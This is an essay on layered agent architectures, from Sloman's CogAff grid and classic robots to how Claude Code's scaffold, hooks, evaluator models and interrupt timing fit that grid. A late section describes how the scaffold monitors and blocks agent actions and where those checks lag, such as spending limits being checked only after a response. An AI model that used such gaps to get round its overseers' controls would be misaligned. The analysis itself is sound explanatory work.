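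Suppose two delivery robots are approaching the same narrow doorway. A reactive layer could stop each robot when the other gets too close. A modelling layer could infer from the other robot's path that it is heading for the door, predict that the two will arrive together, and slow its own robot early.

The three layers run at the same time and may propose incompatible actions, so Ferguson added two kinds of control rule. Censors stop selected information from reaching a layer, and suppressors stop selected commands from leaving one. For instance, if the planning layer is steering around a known obstacle, a censor can hide that obstacle from the reactive layer so that layer doesn't make the robot swerve. Brooks's higher behaviours also override lower ones, but they do so through particular wires inside the lower behaviours. Ferguson's rules sit outside the layers, which makes it easier to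 change a layer without rebuilding its neighbours.

Like meta-management, the modelling layer has to represent goals and beliefs, because it uses them to explain an agent's behaviour. Ferguson's tests also included "reflective goal monitoring" in scenarios with a single agent, so the layer did more than predict other agents. But a model of an agent's goals and next actions need not describe how its planner is working. A TouringMachine could correctly predict that it would miss a deadline without discovering that the cause was planning in too much detail.

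He also tested the trade-offs between efficiency and reliability in predicting goal conflicts, and between efficiency and sensitivity in monitoring the environment. An agent that checks its models more often will catch more problems but have less time to act on them. The robot nursemaid faces the same trade-off when choosing how low to set the attention filter.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a layered architecture called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft for testing new technology. Remote Agent had three main components. A planner and scheduler turned goals sent from the ground into a plan, and an executive carried out the plan by issuing detailed commands. The third component, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out which parts had failed and how to recover.

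The executive resembles the sequencer in a three-layer robot. Gat, writing the year before the flight, mentions a spacecraft application of his sequencing language in which the sequencer asks the deliberator for a complete plan and then executes it. Like a meta-management layer, Livingstone monitored, diagnosed and suggested corrections, but it did this for valves, switches and electronics, not for the planner's reasoning.

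Engineers tested the system by simulating faults. When an electronics unit appeared to fail, Remote Agent reset it. It recognised that one sensor was giving false readings, and when a thruster seemed to be stuck off, Remote Agent switched to controlling the spacecraft without it.

On the second day, a real software fault stopped Remote Agent from switching off the ion engine as planned. Two processes in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The fault depended on an unlikely coincidence of timing and had not shown up in ground tests. Controllers on Earth saw that the command was missing, suspended the experiment and found the cause. They ran a shorter test later that week, and by its end Remote Agent had met all the experiment's objectives.

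Livingstone could diagnose a stuck thruster because its model covered thrusters. The deadlock was in the agent's own processing, and people had to detect and correct it. A simple timer might have caught this fault, but the engineers could not have learned from it why the executive had stopped. The flight is strong evidence that a layered agent can plan, act and recover from broken equipment far from help, but not that it can detect and correct faults in its own processing.

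### Robo-CAMAL and its changing priorities

Robo-CAMAL, a small mobile robot at the University of Hull, has a more direct connection with Sloman's work. In *robo-CAMAL*, Davis and Gwatkin (2010) trace its treatment of motivation to an earlier CogAff project. The robot has reactive and deliberative components but no meta-deliberative layer. It operates in a walled maze with a blue ball and two other robots, one red and one black, and its possible goals include finding, tracking and hitting each of these objects.

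The designers list those goals in advance in a "domain model", along with the beliefs the robot can hold and the actions it can perform. The robot adjusts each goal's importance, which starts at 0.5 and normally rises by 0.02 at each step, up to 0.95. It returns to 0.5 if the robot achieves the goal and drops to 0.1 after several failures in a row.

Suppose someone takes the ball away while Robo-CAMAL is trying to hit it. After repeated failures, the goal's importance drops to 0.1 and the robot turns to something else. The importance then climbs back to 0.5 over 20 ordinary steps, by which time the ball may have returned. This simple arithmetic keeps the robot from pursuing a failing goal indefinitely or abandoning it permanently. It works like a motive generator that can only reactivate motives from a fixed list.

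Robo-CAMAL also learns which actions achieve which goals. It stores associations, each linking a belief, a goal and an action to a number for how well the combination has worked. A new association starts at 0.5. One success raises it to 0.545 and one failure lowers it to 0.465, and further results move it towards limits of 0.95 and 0.15. When several goals are available, the robot favours associations with a good record, an important goal and a recent belief. (Davis and Gwatkin call the number for past success "insistence", but it doesn't measure how strongly a motive captures attention, which is what Sloman means by the word.)

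To test the learning, Davis and Gwatkin gave the robot one goal at a time and no associations. They used three kinds of goal, three objects and six environments, with three five-minute runs for each combination, making 162 runs. Of the associations whose value rose above 0.65 for even one cycle, 210 were correct and 159 were wrong, which is only slightly better than chance. Of those that stayed above 0.65 for two and a half minutes, 68 were correct and 3 were wrong.

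The stricter test makes the robot's knowledge look much better by discarding most of what the robot had learned. Correct associations fell from 2.59 to 0.84 per ten minutes of running. A designer would have to choose between faster learning and more reliable learning. The experiment also had no purely reactive robot for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the deliberative layer contributed.

Robo-CAMAL cannot replace its own list of goals, which Davis and Gwatkin call an "attitude". A person has to change it while the robot is off. Davis and Gwatkin report that related programs in simulated worlds use a higher layer to change attitudes during a run, and they propose adding one to the robot. *Robo-CAMAL* (Gwatkin, 2009), the doctoral thesis behind the project, also discusses a meta-cognitive layer as a possible improvement. The robot shows that CogAff ideas about motives can work in a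 physical machine, but it does not test the schema's most distinctive part, the meta-management layer.

### Dora and the goals of an exploring robot

Nick Hawes, then at Birmingham, and his colleagues built a robot that could produce goals its operators had not listed individually. *Dora The Explorer* (Hawes, Hanheide and colleagues, 2010) describes a mobile robot with "a sense of curiosity" and a drive to explore. In *Home Alone*, also by Hawes, Hanheide and colleagues, someone gives the robot an incomplete tour of a building and then leaves it on its own. The robot has to collect the missing knowledge and check and correct what it already has.

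The goals come from gaps in the robot's knowledge. If Dora's map shows a doorway but nothing beyond it, a generator can produce the goal of exploring there. If the map contains a room of unknown type, another can produce the goal of finding out whether it is, say, a kitchen or an office. A designer wrote the generators, but the particular goals depend on the building and what the robot has seen.

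Wyatt, Hanheide and colleagues say the robot gains "a degree of self-understanding" from representing what it knows and how its actions would change that. This is a step towards Sloman's top row, since the robot uses information about its own knowledge to choose goals. But knowing that a room's type is missing from the map differs from knowing that a method of reasoning about rooms works badly. The second kind of knowledge would let the robot change how it reasons as well as where it goes next.

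Knowledge gaps can produce more goals than the robot has time to consider, so Wyatt and colleagues included a goal management system that chooses among them quickly. Hanheide, Hawes and colleagues (2010) generalized the arrangement in *A Framework for Goal Generation and Management*. As in the Birmingham designs for the nursemaid, separate mechanisms generate goals, filter them and select which to pursue. The planner then handles only the selected goals.

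In *Motivations for MADbot*, Coddington considers a Mars rover that generates goals from changes in its drives while it is planning and acting. One of her designs keeps the drives outside the planner, much as Sloman recommended, and the other builds them into the planner's model of the world. The second design lets the planner foresee that a long journey will create a need to recharge and plan for it. Keeping the drives outside lets a designer change them without rewriting the planner's model, but the planner may not expect a need until it arises.

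Hawes's *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) separates three problems: how a system represents its needs, how it generates particular goals from them, and how it selects which goals to act on. This distinction helps in comparing these robots. The 3T repair robot selects and orders many goals, but people supply most of them. Robo-CAMAL selects among goals and varies their importance, but its designers wrote the full list. Dora has a general drive to fill gaps in its knowledge and generates particular goals from that drive. None of the three robots produces a new drive, which would require something like Sloman's generators of generators.

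### When do extra layers pay?

Each layer takes time to build and run, and some robots did well with only two. Two of the 3T projects left out the planner. One robot at NASA's Johnson Space Center searched a laboratory for people wearing shirts of particular colours, then tried to recognise their faces. It looked for up to four colours over 30 or 40 minutes. When researchers showed it a colour and then hid it, the robot stopped, investigated and resumed its search. Another robot, Chip, collected hundreds of pieces of rubbish over many trials, sometimes running for several hours without difficulty.

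The planner was useful when an early choice affected what the robot could do later. At MITRE, a research organisation, a 3T robot had to travel through an office building to reach a lift. If someone blocked a corridor, its planner could find another route and check whether the detour would make the robot miss a deadline. If so, the robot could abandon the journey immediately and return to report the failure, whereas a robot without a planner might have spent the remaining time on a hopeless route.

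Gat's robot Alfred allows a closer comparison because it did two different tasks at a 1993 competition. In the first, it had to leave a furnished office through one of three possible doors. It wandered for a minute to estimate its position, then tried each door in turn, and came second without any planning. In the second, which no other robot finished, it had to find a coffee pot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a map but didn't know where it was on it, so it followed walls and recorded its turns until they matched only one place. Its deliberator did the matching and planned the routes. People had to tell Alfred when the pot was near because it couldn't detect one.

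The deliberator used simple exhaustive searches, which were fast enough because the maze was small. One person wrote all the code for the competition in three days. Gat took this as an argument for the sequencer, since reliable routines below the deliberator had made planning easy. It also suggests that a layer may be worth adding even if it is simple.

Whether planning saves time depends on how long it takes and how quickly the world changes. Suppose a robot needs 10 seconds to find a route that will save it 40 seconds of driving, but the route is useless if someone moves a trolley in the meantime. If the chance of this is q, planning takes 10 seconds and saves 40(1 − q) seconds of driving on average, so it is worthwhile only when q is below 0.75. In a busier corridor, the robot would do better to set off at once and react to what it meets.

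Evidence from controlled tests is similarly mixed. Hanheide and colleagues ran their exploring robot with and without the goal framework. They concluded that the framework made goal-directed behaviour more robust in a changing environment and simplified the problems other parts of the system had to solve. This supports the Birmingham idea of managing goals separately from planning. However, they compared two versions of one robot, so a different planner might gain less from the framework.

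Matthias Scheutz and Brian Logan, who had both worked with Sloman, made simulated agents with different architectures compete to survive in a shared environment. In *Affective vs. Deliberative Agent Control* (2001), they compared agents that could plan with "affective" agents, whose reactions changed with simpler internal states, such as one resembling hunger. Each kind did better in some environments. This fits Sloman's view that designs suit particular niches, and it is evidence against assuming that a planner improves every agent.

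The AI researcher Joanna Bryson compared schemes for choosing the next action in *Cross Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, a survey of behaviour-based robots, layered robots, belief-desire-intention agents and others. She recommends that designers borrow strategies that have proved useful elsewhere. In a separate experiment from 2000, she used a simulated world by Toby Tyrrell in which a small animal must eat, drink, avoid predators, sleep safely and mate. Tyrrell's best scheme let every need influence every choice of action. Bryson's animal did better with a scheme that chose one need first and then considered only the actions that served it, while still checking for emergencies.

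Both those schemes are reactive by Sloman's definition, so Bryson's result is about how to organise the bottom row of Sloman's grid, not whether to add another row. It does weaken the assumption that an agent chooses better by taking everything into account. An animal that weighs thirst, hunger and tiredness at every step may keep changing direction between the river and its food, while one that has settled on drinking reaches the water.

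## Are the layers grades of purpose?

Extra layers do not always help a robot do its job, but they might still mark grades of purpose, with a purely reactive agent at the bottom and an agent with meta-management at the top. The argument for this ranking is based on which faults each kind of agent can correct.

A thermostat set to 20°C corrects the temperature of a house whenever it drifts. If the controller also had a planner and a model of the house, it could compare running the boiler with closing a motorised window, and choose the window before trying either. With meta-management, it could discover from its records that it spends half the night refining plans that save a few pence, and settle for rougher ones. If the records showed that every plan for reaching 20°C had failed since the boiler lost pressure, it could give up the target until someone repaired the boiler. Each added layer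 lets the controller escape a kind of fault it would otherwise repeat, first a poor method of heating and then a poor way of planning.

The layers also seem to build on one another. Sloman's diagrams label reactive mechanisms as the oldest in evolution and meta-management as the newest, and much of meta-management consists of supervising deliberation. But to test the ranking, we need to know where in it purpose begins.

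### Desire-like and belief-like states

Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz (2005), in *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes*, defined two kinds of control state broadly enough to cover simple machines. A state is desire-like if its function is to get the system to preserve or change something in the world, which may include the system itself. A state is belief-like if its function is to provide information that helps desire-like states fulfil their functions.

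An old mechanical thermostat has both a desire-like and a belief-like state. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, until it touches a contact and switches on the heating. Turning the dial moves the contact. The position of the contact is desire-like, because its function is to get the heating to bring the room to a certain temperature. The bend of the strip is belief-like, because its function is to track the temperature the room has now.

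These states can change separately, with different effects. If someone turns the dial down from 20 to 15, the heating stops although the room is no warmer. If someone holds an ice cube against the strip, the strip gives a false reading and the heating runs in a warm room. Removing the ice corrects this without any change to the dial.

The word "function" stops the definitions from applying to everything. A pond becomes level again after a stone drops into it, but no part of the pond has the function of levelling it. The thermostat's contact has a function because a designer put it there to set the temperature, and natural selection can give functions to the parts of an animal. Philosophers disagree about what gives a thing its function, so they can also disagree about what the definitions apply to.

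*Folk-Psychological Explanations* also uses a thermostat to illustrate what it calls "cognitive teleology", which a system has if its thoughts guide it to its goals. The thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so, and therefore closes the switch. This description attributes more to the thermostat than the 2005 definitions do. The strip carries information about the temperature, but nothing in the device carries the information that closing the switch would warm the room, although the wiring makes that true. A planner needs such information because it has to work out what would happen if it closed the switch or the window.

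On these definitions, goal-directed states exist below the deliberative layer. A planner adds information about ways to reach a goal, and meta-management adds information about how the pursuit is going. Both can produce further goals, such as finishing a plan or spending less time on planning, but an agent needs neither to have a goal.

The definitions are harder to apply to a robot whose sensor drives its brake directly. The wiring has the function of preventing collisions, so it arguably counts as desire-like, but nobody could change the robot's aim without also changing its response. The thermostat is a clearer case because its target can change without anything else changing.

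Reactive mechanisms can also do much more than hold one quantity steady. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), Sloman recalls being surprised to read that a purely reactive robot would be helpless if an obstacle blocked its way to a visible target, because he had been teaching students for years how such robots can go round obstacles. He also counts Nils Nilsson's "teleoreactive" programs as reactive. Such a program has an ordered list of conditions, each paired with an action, and keeps performing the action for the first condition that holds. The goal is at the top of the list, and the actions tend to bring about conditions higher up, so after a setback the program drops to a lower entry and works its way up again.

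Sloman thinks the vast majority of organisms have only reactive mechanisms. If purpose required deliberation, nearly all living things would lack it, including many that find food, avoid predators and look after their young.

### The space of possible minds

Even if purpose begins in the bottom layer, Sloman's wider picture of minds makes it doubtful that the layers above it are successive grades of purpose. According to Beaudoin's *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, Sloman proposed in 1984 or earlier that researchers should study the "space of possible minds", the vast range of information-processing architectures that animals, people and machines could have.

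Sloman proposes that this space contains many small discontinuities. He thinks researchers often mistakenly look for a single boundary between things with minds and things without, and when they fail to find one, mistakenly conclude that minds form a continuum. Quantities such as signal strength can vary smoothly, but structure cannot, because a working program can't contain half of a conditional instruction. Evolution also proceeds in discrete steps, since genes do not vary continuously and only a finite number of generations can fit into any period.

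Beaudoin applies this to the layers. An architecture that can schedule its own deliberation is capable of new kinds of activity, and is not just further along a "scheduling dimension" than one with no scheduling mechanism. Meta-management also makes new kinds of activity possible, beyond making an agent more reflective.

Discontinuous things can still be ranked, as the floors of a building are. The greater difficulty is that designs can differ in several ways at once. Suppose a design can have or lack each of ten mechanisms, in any combination, and that one design outranks another only if it has everything the other has and something more. The 1,024 possible designs form 523,776 pairs, and one design outranks the other in only about 11% of them. In the rest, each design has something that the other lacks.

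That calculation treats the mechanisms as independent. If each mechanism required the one before it, there would be only 11 possible designs, and any two of them could be ranked. The ranking of the three layers therefore depends on whether an agent can have a higher layer without the ones below it.

A grade is also more informative about one piece of control than about the agent that contains it. Grading the whole agent suggests that its highest layer is in charge, but Sloman's layers run side by side, and he points out that higher levels need not always dominate lower ones. In grief, for instance, the meta-management layer partly loses control of attention. Someone who jumps back from a garden hose has all three layers, but the jump is reactive.

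### Three cases that strain the ranking

A self-tuning controller monitors its own control but does no planning. Suppose it regulates the temperature of a tank. At each step it changes the temperature by k times the error, which leaves an error 1 − k times as large. With k at 0.5, the error halves at every step. With k at 2.2, every correction overshoots, and an error of 1 degree becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73. A second loop counts sign changes in the error and halves k after three in a row. With k at 1.1, the next errors are 0.17 and −0.02, and the temperature settles.

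The second loop does the three things that make up meta-management: it monitors how well the first loop is controlling, compares that with a standard, and changes how the first loop controls. But it never represents an alternative value of k or predicts what a different value would do. If this counts as meta-management, an agent can have the meta-management layer without the deliberative one, and the layers no longer form a single order.

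Sloman would probably not regard a count of sign changes as non-trivial introspection, because it falls well short of the lasting, high-level descriptions he requires. He does accept that feedback loops involve a primitive sort of introspection, and that learning can make the resulting changes last.

Excluding the controller preserves the order of the layers but weakens the original argument for grading them. Meta-management was ranked highest because it lets an agent revise how it pursues a goal, but the controller, a reactive device, does this with a counter and a division by two. Robo-CAMAL similarly drops a failing goal by lowering a number. Meta-management must then differ from the other layers in how much the agent can represent about its own processes, and so in how many kinds of fault it can find.

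A chess program, by contrast, can compare vast numbers of positions that have never occurred on any board. Its specification of checkmate is desire-like, because the specification's function is to make the program choose moves that lead to checkmate. But if the program has no motive generator, it will never pursue anything except winning at chess. Sloman says that chess and theorem-proving programs don't enjoy what they do or get bored by it, and that they lack the architectural basis for human-like wanting and caring. This is compatible with the 2005 definitions, because a state can be desire-like without the many connections to other states that a human desire has.

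A hypothetical small pond animal has separate mechanisms that respond to hunger, bright light, dry skin and the shadow of a predator. The strongest drive suppresses the others. The animal has no planner, so it cannot work out that feeding now would make hiding easier later. It still has several aims of its own, and it stops feeding when a shadow falls on it.

If the layers are grades of purpose, this animal ranks below the chess program. Anyone who thinks purpose mainly means having ends of one's own would reverse the order.

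### Ranking by where goals come from

Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno's 1995 paper *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* sets out a ranking of that second kind, with three tiers defined in Z, a mathematical language for specifying software. An object has attributes and a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object that also has goals, which are states of affairs to be achieved in the environment. An autonomous agent is an agent that also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead it to generate and adopt goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

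Each tier contains the next, so every autonomous agent is an agent and every agent is an object. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) adds a wider tier of "entities", which need only have attributes.

An agent in this sense need not do much. An unused cup on a table is an object, but when someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it has one. Whether it counts as an agent can also depend on the observer. A waiter may leave a half-full cup of lemon tea because a customer is using it, or clear it away because he thinks nobody is.

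A robot that rivets panels onto a hull belongs in the same tier as the cup if its goals come from someone else. The robot does far more than the cup, but the tiers do not depend on how an agent achieves a goal. The goal may even be implicit in the robot's hardware.

The top tier prevents a regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, no goal would have a source, so some agents must generate their own. Luck and d'Inverno describe a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of fitting tyres to cars, but it may generate a goal of recharging when its power runs low, or of pausing when it is about to overheat. They call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment, without anyone imposing them.

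This tier is easier to enter than it first appears. An autonomous agent in their specification selects goals from a repository of known goals rather than inventing them. It chooses the set with the greatest "motivational effect", which is a single number.

Motivations are also hard to separate from goals. Luck and d'Inverno say that a motivation, unlike a goal, is not a describable state of affairs in the environment. Greed fits that description, but they define the robot's hunger in terms of maintaining its power levels, which is easy to describe. They could reply that a power level is inside the robot, or that maintaining something differs from achieving it. But many thermostats have a frost guard that turns on the heating near freezing, whatever the dial setting. If a designer called this a motivation of self-preservation, the thermostat would seem to qualify as autonomous. Excluding it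 from the autonomous tier would require a stricter account of motivation.

### Control and origin vary separately

The chess program ranks above the pond animal by layer but below it in Luck and d'Inverno's tiers, because the layers concern how an agent controls its pursuit of a goal, while the tiers concern where the goal came from. The table sorts some examples by both.

| Mechanisms | Others supply the top-level goals | The agent's own generators produce them |
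|---|---|---|
| Reactive only | Thermostat, self-tuning controller | Pond animal |
| Reactive and deliberative | Chess program | Dora, the exploring robot |
| Reactive, deliberative and meta-management | HACKER, the self-debugging program | Adult human |

HACKER belongs in the left-hand column because its user set its problems. Sloman treats it as an early exception among AI systems, most of which planned and acted without observing their own processes.

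Every cell in the table contains an example, so neither an agent's layers nor the source of its goals determines the other. This concerns only which designs are possible, and the two features may still go together in practice. Animals, for example, all seem to belong in the right-hand column, because evolution could not have produced their goals any other way.

The layers do limit what kinds of motive an agent can generate. The pond animal can have a drive to feed, but not a lasting wish for revenge. An agent needs some ability to represent its own thinking before it can want to stop brooding. Adding a layer makes new motives possible, but something still has to generate them.

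Some robots also fall between the columns, such as Dora, whose designers wrote its goal generators but not each particular goal. Where such a robot belongs depends on whether "own" refers to the goals or to the mechanisms that produce them.

### Which disputes about "real" purpose rest on a confusion?

One person might say that a thermostat has a real purpose because it detects and corrects errors, and another that the purpose really belongs to the householder who set the dial. Both claims can be true, since the first is about control and the second is about where the purpose came from, and no experiment on the thermostat would decide between them.

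The same thing happens when someone insists that only a planner has real goals and a critic replies that the pond animal at least has goals of its own. They could agree on every fact about both agents and still argue, because each uses "real" to refer to a different column or row of the table.

A single argument can confuse adapting behaviour with generating goals. Luck and d'Inverno begin their 1998 paper with a standard from the AI researcher Luc Steels, who held that an autonomous system must be able to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. By this standard, most robots are automatic but not autonomous, because they depend on their designers' control. Luck and d'Inverno then argue that only a motivated system can have this kind of independence. But the self-tuning controller adapts its behaviour while it operates, and it has no motivation in their sense, because its target comes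 entirely from whoever set it. A system's ability to adapt its behaviour is therefore not evidence that it generates its own goals.

Sloman had little patience with arguments about what counts as "real". He imagined a mathematician without a body, who becomes excited when a proof is nearly complete and anxious when it begins to look flawed. He expected critics to insist that such a being would have no real desires, and compared this to denying that a circle is a "real" ellipse. He had used the same comparison earlier to show that a classification can depend on its use, since counting circles as ellipses suits mathematicians but not people who make wheels.

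He also thought finer distinctions would be useful in practice. A brain-damaged patient who knows what is happening around him but has lost the ability to care about it differs from one who cares but cannot tell what is happening. Their doctors and relatives need to know what each patient can still do, and asking which of them has more of a mind is unlikely to help with that.

Even if everyone distinguished control from origin, other disagreements would remain. Some people think that nothing has a real purpose unless it can feel satisfaction or frustration, and the table does not cover feelings. Others would deny that the factory robot's goals are its own, since its designers decided that its goals would concern tyres. Luck and d'Inverno put the robot in their highest tier because it generates goals as it works. Someone who requires independence from the designers would move it to the left-hand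 column, but would then have to explain why goal generators produced by natural selection are any different.

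## Which layers does a language-model agent have?

Vicent Botti thinks language-model agents are less new than their publicity suggests. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) reviews the reactive, deliberative and hybrid designs of earlier decades, including TouringMachines and 3T, and claims that many modern agents implicitly follow the same layered approach. He makes this claim in a single sentence, and testing it requires examining the parts of a current agent.

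### One coding task

Claude Code is a coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides it into a model that reasons and a scaffold (the company calls it a "harness") that provides tools and manages the model's input.

In an example from Anthropic, someone types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file of program code. The scaffold combines this prompt with standing instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far, and sends them to the model. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text requesting that the scaffold run the tests. The scaffold runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model next requests the code and its tests. It then edits the code and has the scaffold run the tests again, and they pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix and contains no tool call, so the scaffold stops.

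OpenAI's agent, Codex, uses a similar loop. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each request to the model is "stateless". The scaffold sends the whole conversation again every time, with the latest result added at the end. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), then after 100 steps the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the scaffold has sent about 5 million. The server can reuse much of its earlier computation, so the total computation grows more slowly than the number of tokens sent. The model doesn't run between calls, and it carries little from one step to the next besides the text of the conversation.

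A bigger job uses more parts. If the failing tests turn out to involve forty files, the model may write a task list and mark each item as pending, in progress or completed. It may also pass some of the searching to a sub-agent, which is a second run of the loop with a separate conversation. Anthropic runs most sub-agents in the background, and the main agent receives only their final results.

The conversation may then approach the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can use in one call. If it does, the scaffold replaces older messages with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early in the job.

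Automatic checks, or "hooks", run at set points in the loop. Anthropic describes one that guards against destructive deletions. When the model issues a command to delete a folder and its contents, the scaffold holds the command and compares it with a pattern for deletion commands. The command matches, so a short script examines it in full, detects the dangerous form and returns a refusal. The scaffold then blocks the command and sends the model the reason. Other hooks use a model to judge the request, or a sub-agent to inspect the files first.

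A developer can also set a condition for finishing, such as a minimum score on a test of a web page. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that a separate evaluator model checks the condition whenever the main model tries to stop. If the condition isn't met, the agent continues working, up to a maximum number of attempts.

After the repair, the agent can wake at intervals to check whether colleagues have commented on it. The person can set the interval or let the model choose one between one minute and one hour.

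### The parts in Sloman's grid

Most of these parts have a plausible place in the CogAff grid, but nearly every placement is open to some objection.

| Part | Nearest box | What is disputed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and returned results | Perception, deliberative | They reach the model only when the scaffold calls it |
| Model call | Central processing, deliberative | A single call may only react |
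| Tool call | Action, deliberative | Ordinary software does the lower-level work |
| Task list | Central processing, deliberative | Newer models do without one |
| Sub-agent | Central processing, deliberative | It could count as a separate agent |
| Context summarising | Central processing, reactive | A threshold triggers it, but a model writes the summary |
| Pattern-matching check | Central processing, reactive | It runs only at set points |
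| Check by another model | Central processing, meta-management | It may judge the work and not the thinking |
| Scheduled wake-up | Central processing, reactive | It waits until the agent is idle |

The top row is the most doubtful because meta-management examines how the agent is thinking, while an evaluator that checks a web page's score examines only the page.

Nothing in the table does the job of Sloman's variable attention filter. There is also no clear equivalent of his alarm mechanism, which can redirect much of the system at once. A hook usually blocks one action without changing the rest of the agent. The optional spending limit has wider effects, since reaching it ends the run and stops any sub-agents still working in the background. An alarm in Sloman's sense would not have to wait for a model's response, but the scaffold compares spending with the limit only after the response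 arrives. The agent can therefore overspend by the cost of that response, plus whatever its sub-agents spend before they stop.

### Three meanings of "has a deliberative layer"

Saying that an agent has a deliberative layer may mean only that the agent somehow compares possible courses of action before taking one. A stronger claim is that a separate mechanism does the comparing, and that a designer could remove or replace it while leaving the rest of the agent in place. Sloman's claim is stronger still, because his layers also run at the same time and can interrupt one another. The 3T robots met all three standards, with a separate planner that worked while the lower tiers kept the robot moving.

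Claude Code's reactive mechanisms pass the first two tests easily. The deletion hook responds to a pattern without considering alternatives, and it is ordinary code outside the model, so a developer can remove it without changing anything else. The mechanisms do less well on concurrency, because hooks that guard tool calls run just before or after a call. Some cruder safeguards do run alongside the process they guard. For example, the scaffold kills a command whose output passes 5 gigabytes, and on Linux a developer can have the operating system kill a command that reaches a set memory limit. These safeguards protect the computer from a runaway command, but they don't monitor the model's reasoning.

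Showing that the agent has even the function of a deliberative layer takes some care. The four-step repair of auth.ts contains no visible comparison of plans. A teleoreactive program, with its ordered list of conditions and actions, could go through the same steps by running the tests if they haven't run, reading the files if the tests fail, and so on. But it could not write the correct edit, because no list of ready-made responses covers every possible bug.

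Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the model explores the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files. This is closer to what Sloman meant, although the model may have considered only that plan. A prompt that Anthropic suggests for fixing bugs is a clearer case. It has the agent try three solutions in parallel, each in its own copy of the code, and then a judge reviews them. The agent builds the alternatives instead of only representing them, but the copies serve much the same purpose as Sloman's "encapsulated" mode, because a mistake in one doesn't change the main copy.

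It is less clear whether a separate mechanism does the planning. In an ordinary session, one model interprets the request, forms the plan, chooses the tools and reads the results. Plan mode changes what that model may do but doesn't add a planner. The written task list looked like such a mechanism, but Anthropic now leaves it off by default for newer models, which it says "track multi-step work without a written todo list". If that is right, the agent still does the tracking without the visible mechanism. Anthropic's description leaves open whether the model tracks its progress internally or works out where it is each time by rereading the conversation.

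Sub-agents provide more separation. Each has its own instructions and conversation, and a developer can restrict its tools. They also provide most of the concurrency, since several can work while the main conversation continues. Within a single conversation, Anthropic lets read-only tools run at the same time but runs tools that make changes one at a time to avoid conflicts. The main model still alternates between thinking and waiting, so while a command runs in the foreground, no model call is under way to reconsider it.

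### When an interruption gets through

How soon an interruption takes effect depends mainly on how it arrives. Suppose that at noon the agent starts a 90-second test run as part of a ten-minute job. If the developer presses the escape key at 12:00:20, the scaffold cancels the test run immediately. If she types a correction instead, the model reads it when the test run ends, at 12:01:30. A scheduled wake-up that comes due at 12:00:20 waits until the whole job finishes, at about 12:10. According to Anthropic, a wake-up that comes due several times during the wait runs only once.

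In Sloman's design, the order would depend on insistence, so a report of a serious fault could interrupt while a trivial one waited. The scaffold's rules ignore what a scheduled check is about, so a check on whether a company's website is working waits just as long as a check for spelling mistakes. The developer can work around this by having an outside system push news of a failure into the session, but then someone has to decide beforehand which events to report this way.

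Part of the delay comes from how these agents call their models. The scaffold assembles a prompt, and the model generates a reply. New information goes into the next prompt, so the scaffold must cancel the reply in progress or wait for it to end. Long commands could make the wait much longer, but a foreground command normally moves to the background after two minutes unless the model has set a longer limit. The model can then do other work, including responding to the correction.

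Older layered robots could also be slow to change their plans, but their lower layers kept steering in the meantime and could brake for a trolley while the planner was still working.

### Does a single pass through the model deliberate?

A language model produces each token in a forward pass, a single run from input to output. (The stages of computation inside it are also called layers, but they are unrelated to Sloman's.) There is a good argument that a forward pass is reactive, since it performs a fixed sequence of operations and cannot go back and try again. Training prepared its responses in advance, much as evolution prepares an insect's.

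Language models don't fit the usual definitions of deliberative or reactive architectures well. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that "agent" itself has no standard definition. It describes deliberative architectures as having internal symbolic representations and the capacity to reason, and reactive ones as having condition-action rules and no internal representation of the environment. Nobody wrote a symbolic model of the world for a language model to use, but it clearly represents more than its latest input.

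Better evidence comes from looking inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, they found internal patterns of activity, called features, that stood for "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

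They then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". The earlier words of the line changed too, so that each version led sensibly to its last word. The model had therefore selected a target before writing the line, and the target influenced the words before it.

This is more than the simplest reactive mechanism can do, since the rhyme word represented something that did not exist yet. It also shows that a goal can operate in a system with no separate planner. But it falls short of deliberation in Sloman's sense, because the experiment showed two candidate words active together but did not show the model composing a line for each and choosing the better one. On this evidence, the choice of word looks more like the "proto-deliberative" competition in a winner-takes-all network, except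 that the winner is a future word rather than a present movement.

The model chose the target at the line break, then used it in later passes to produce the line. This result concerns one model and one kind of task, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The finding shows that a model sometimes looks beyond the next word, but it leaves open how far ahead, or how thoroughly, larger models plan when they write code.

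### Written reasoning

Current models often write out reasoning before they act, and this changes what the agent can compute. Suppose a forward pass has 60 stages. The model then has at most 60 sequential steps to compute the next token, however hard the problem is. If it first writes 500 tokens of reasoning, each pass can build on what the earlier ones wrote, giving up to 30,000 sequential steps. The text also serves as the temporary memory that deliberation needs, because the model can write down two plans and refer back to both.

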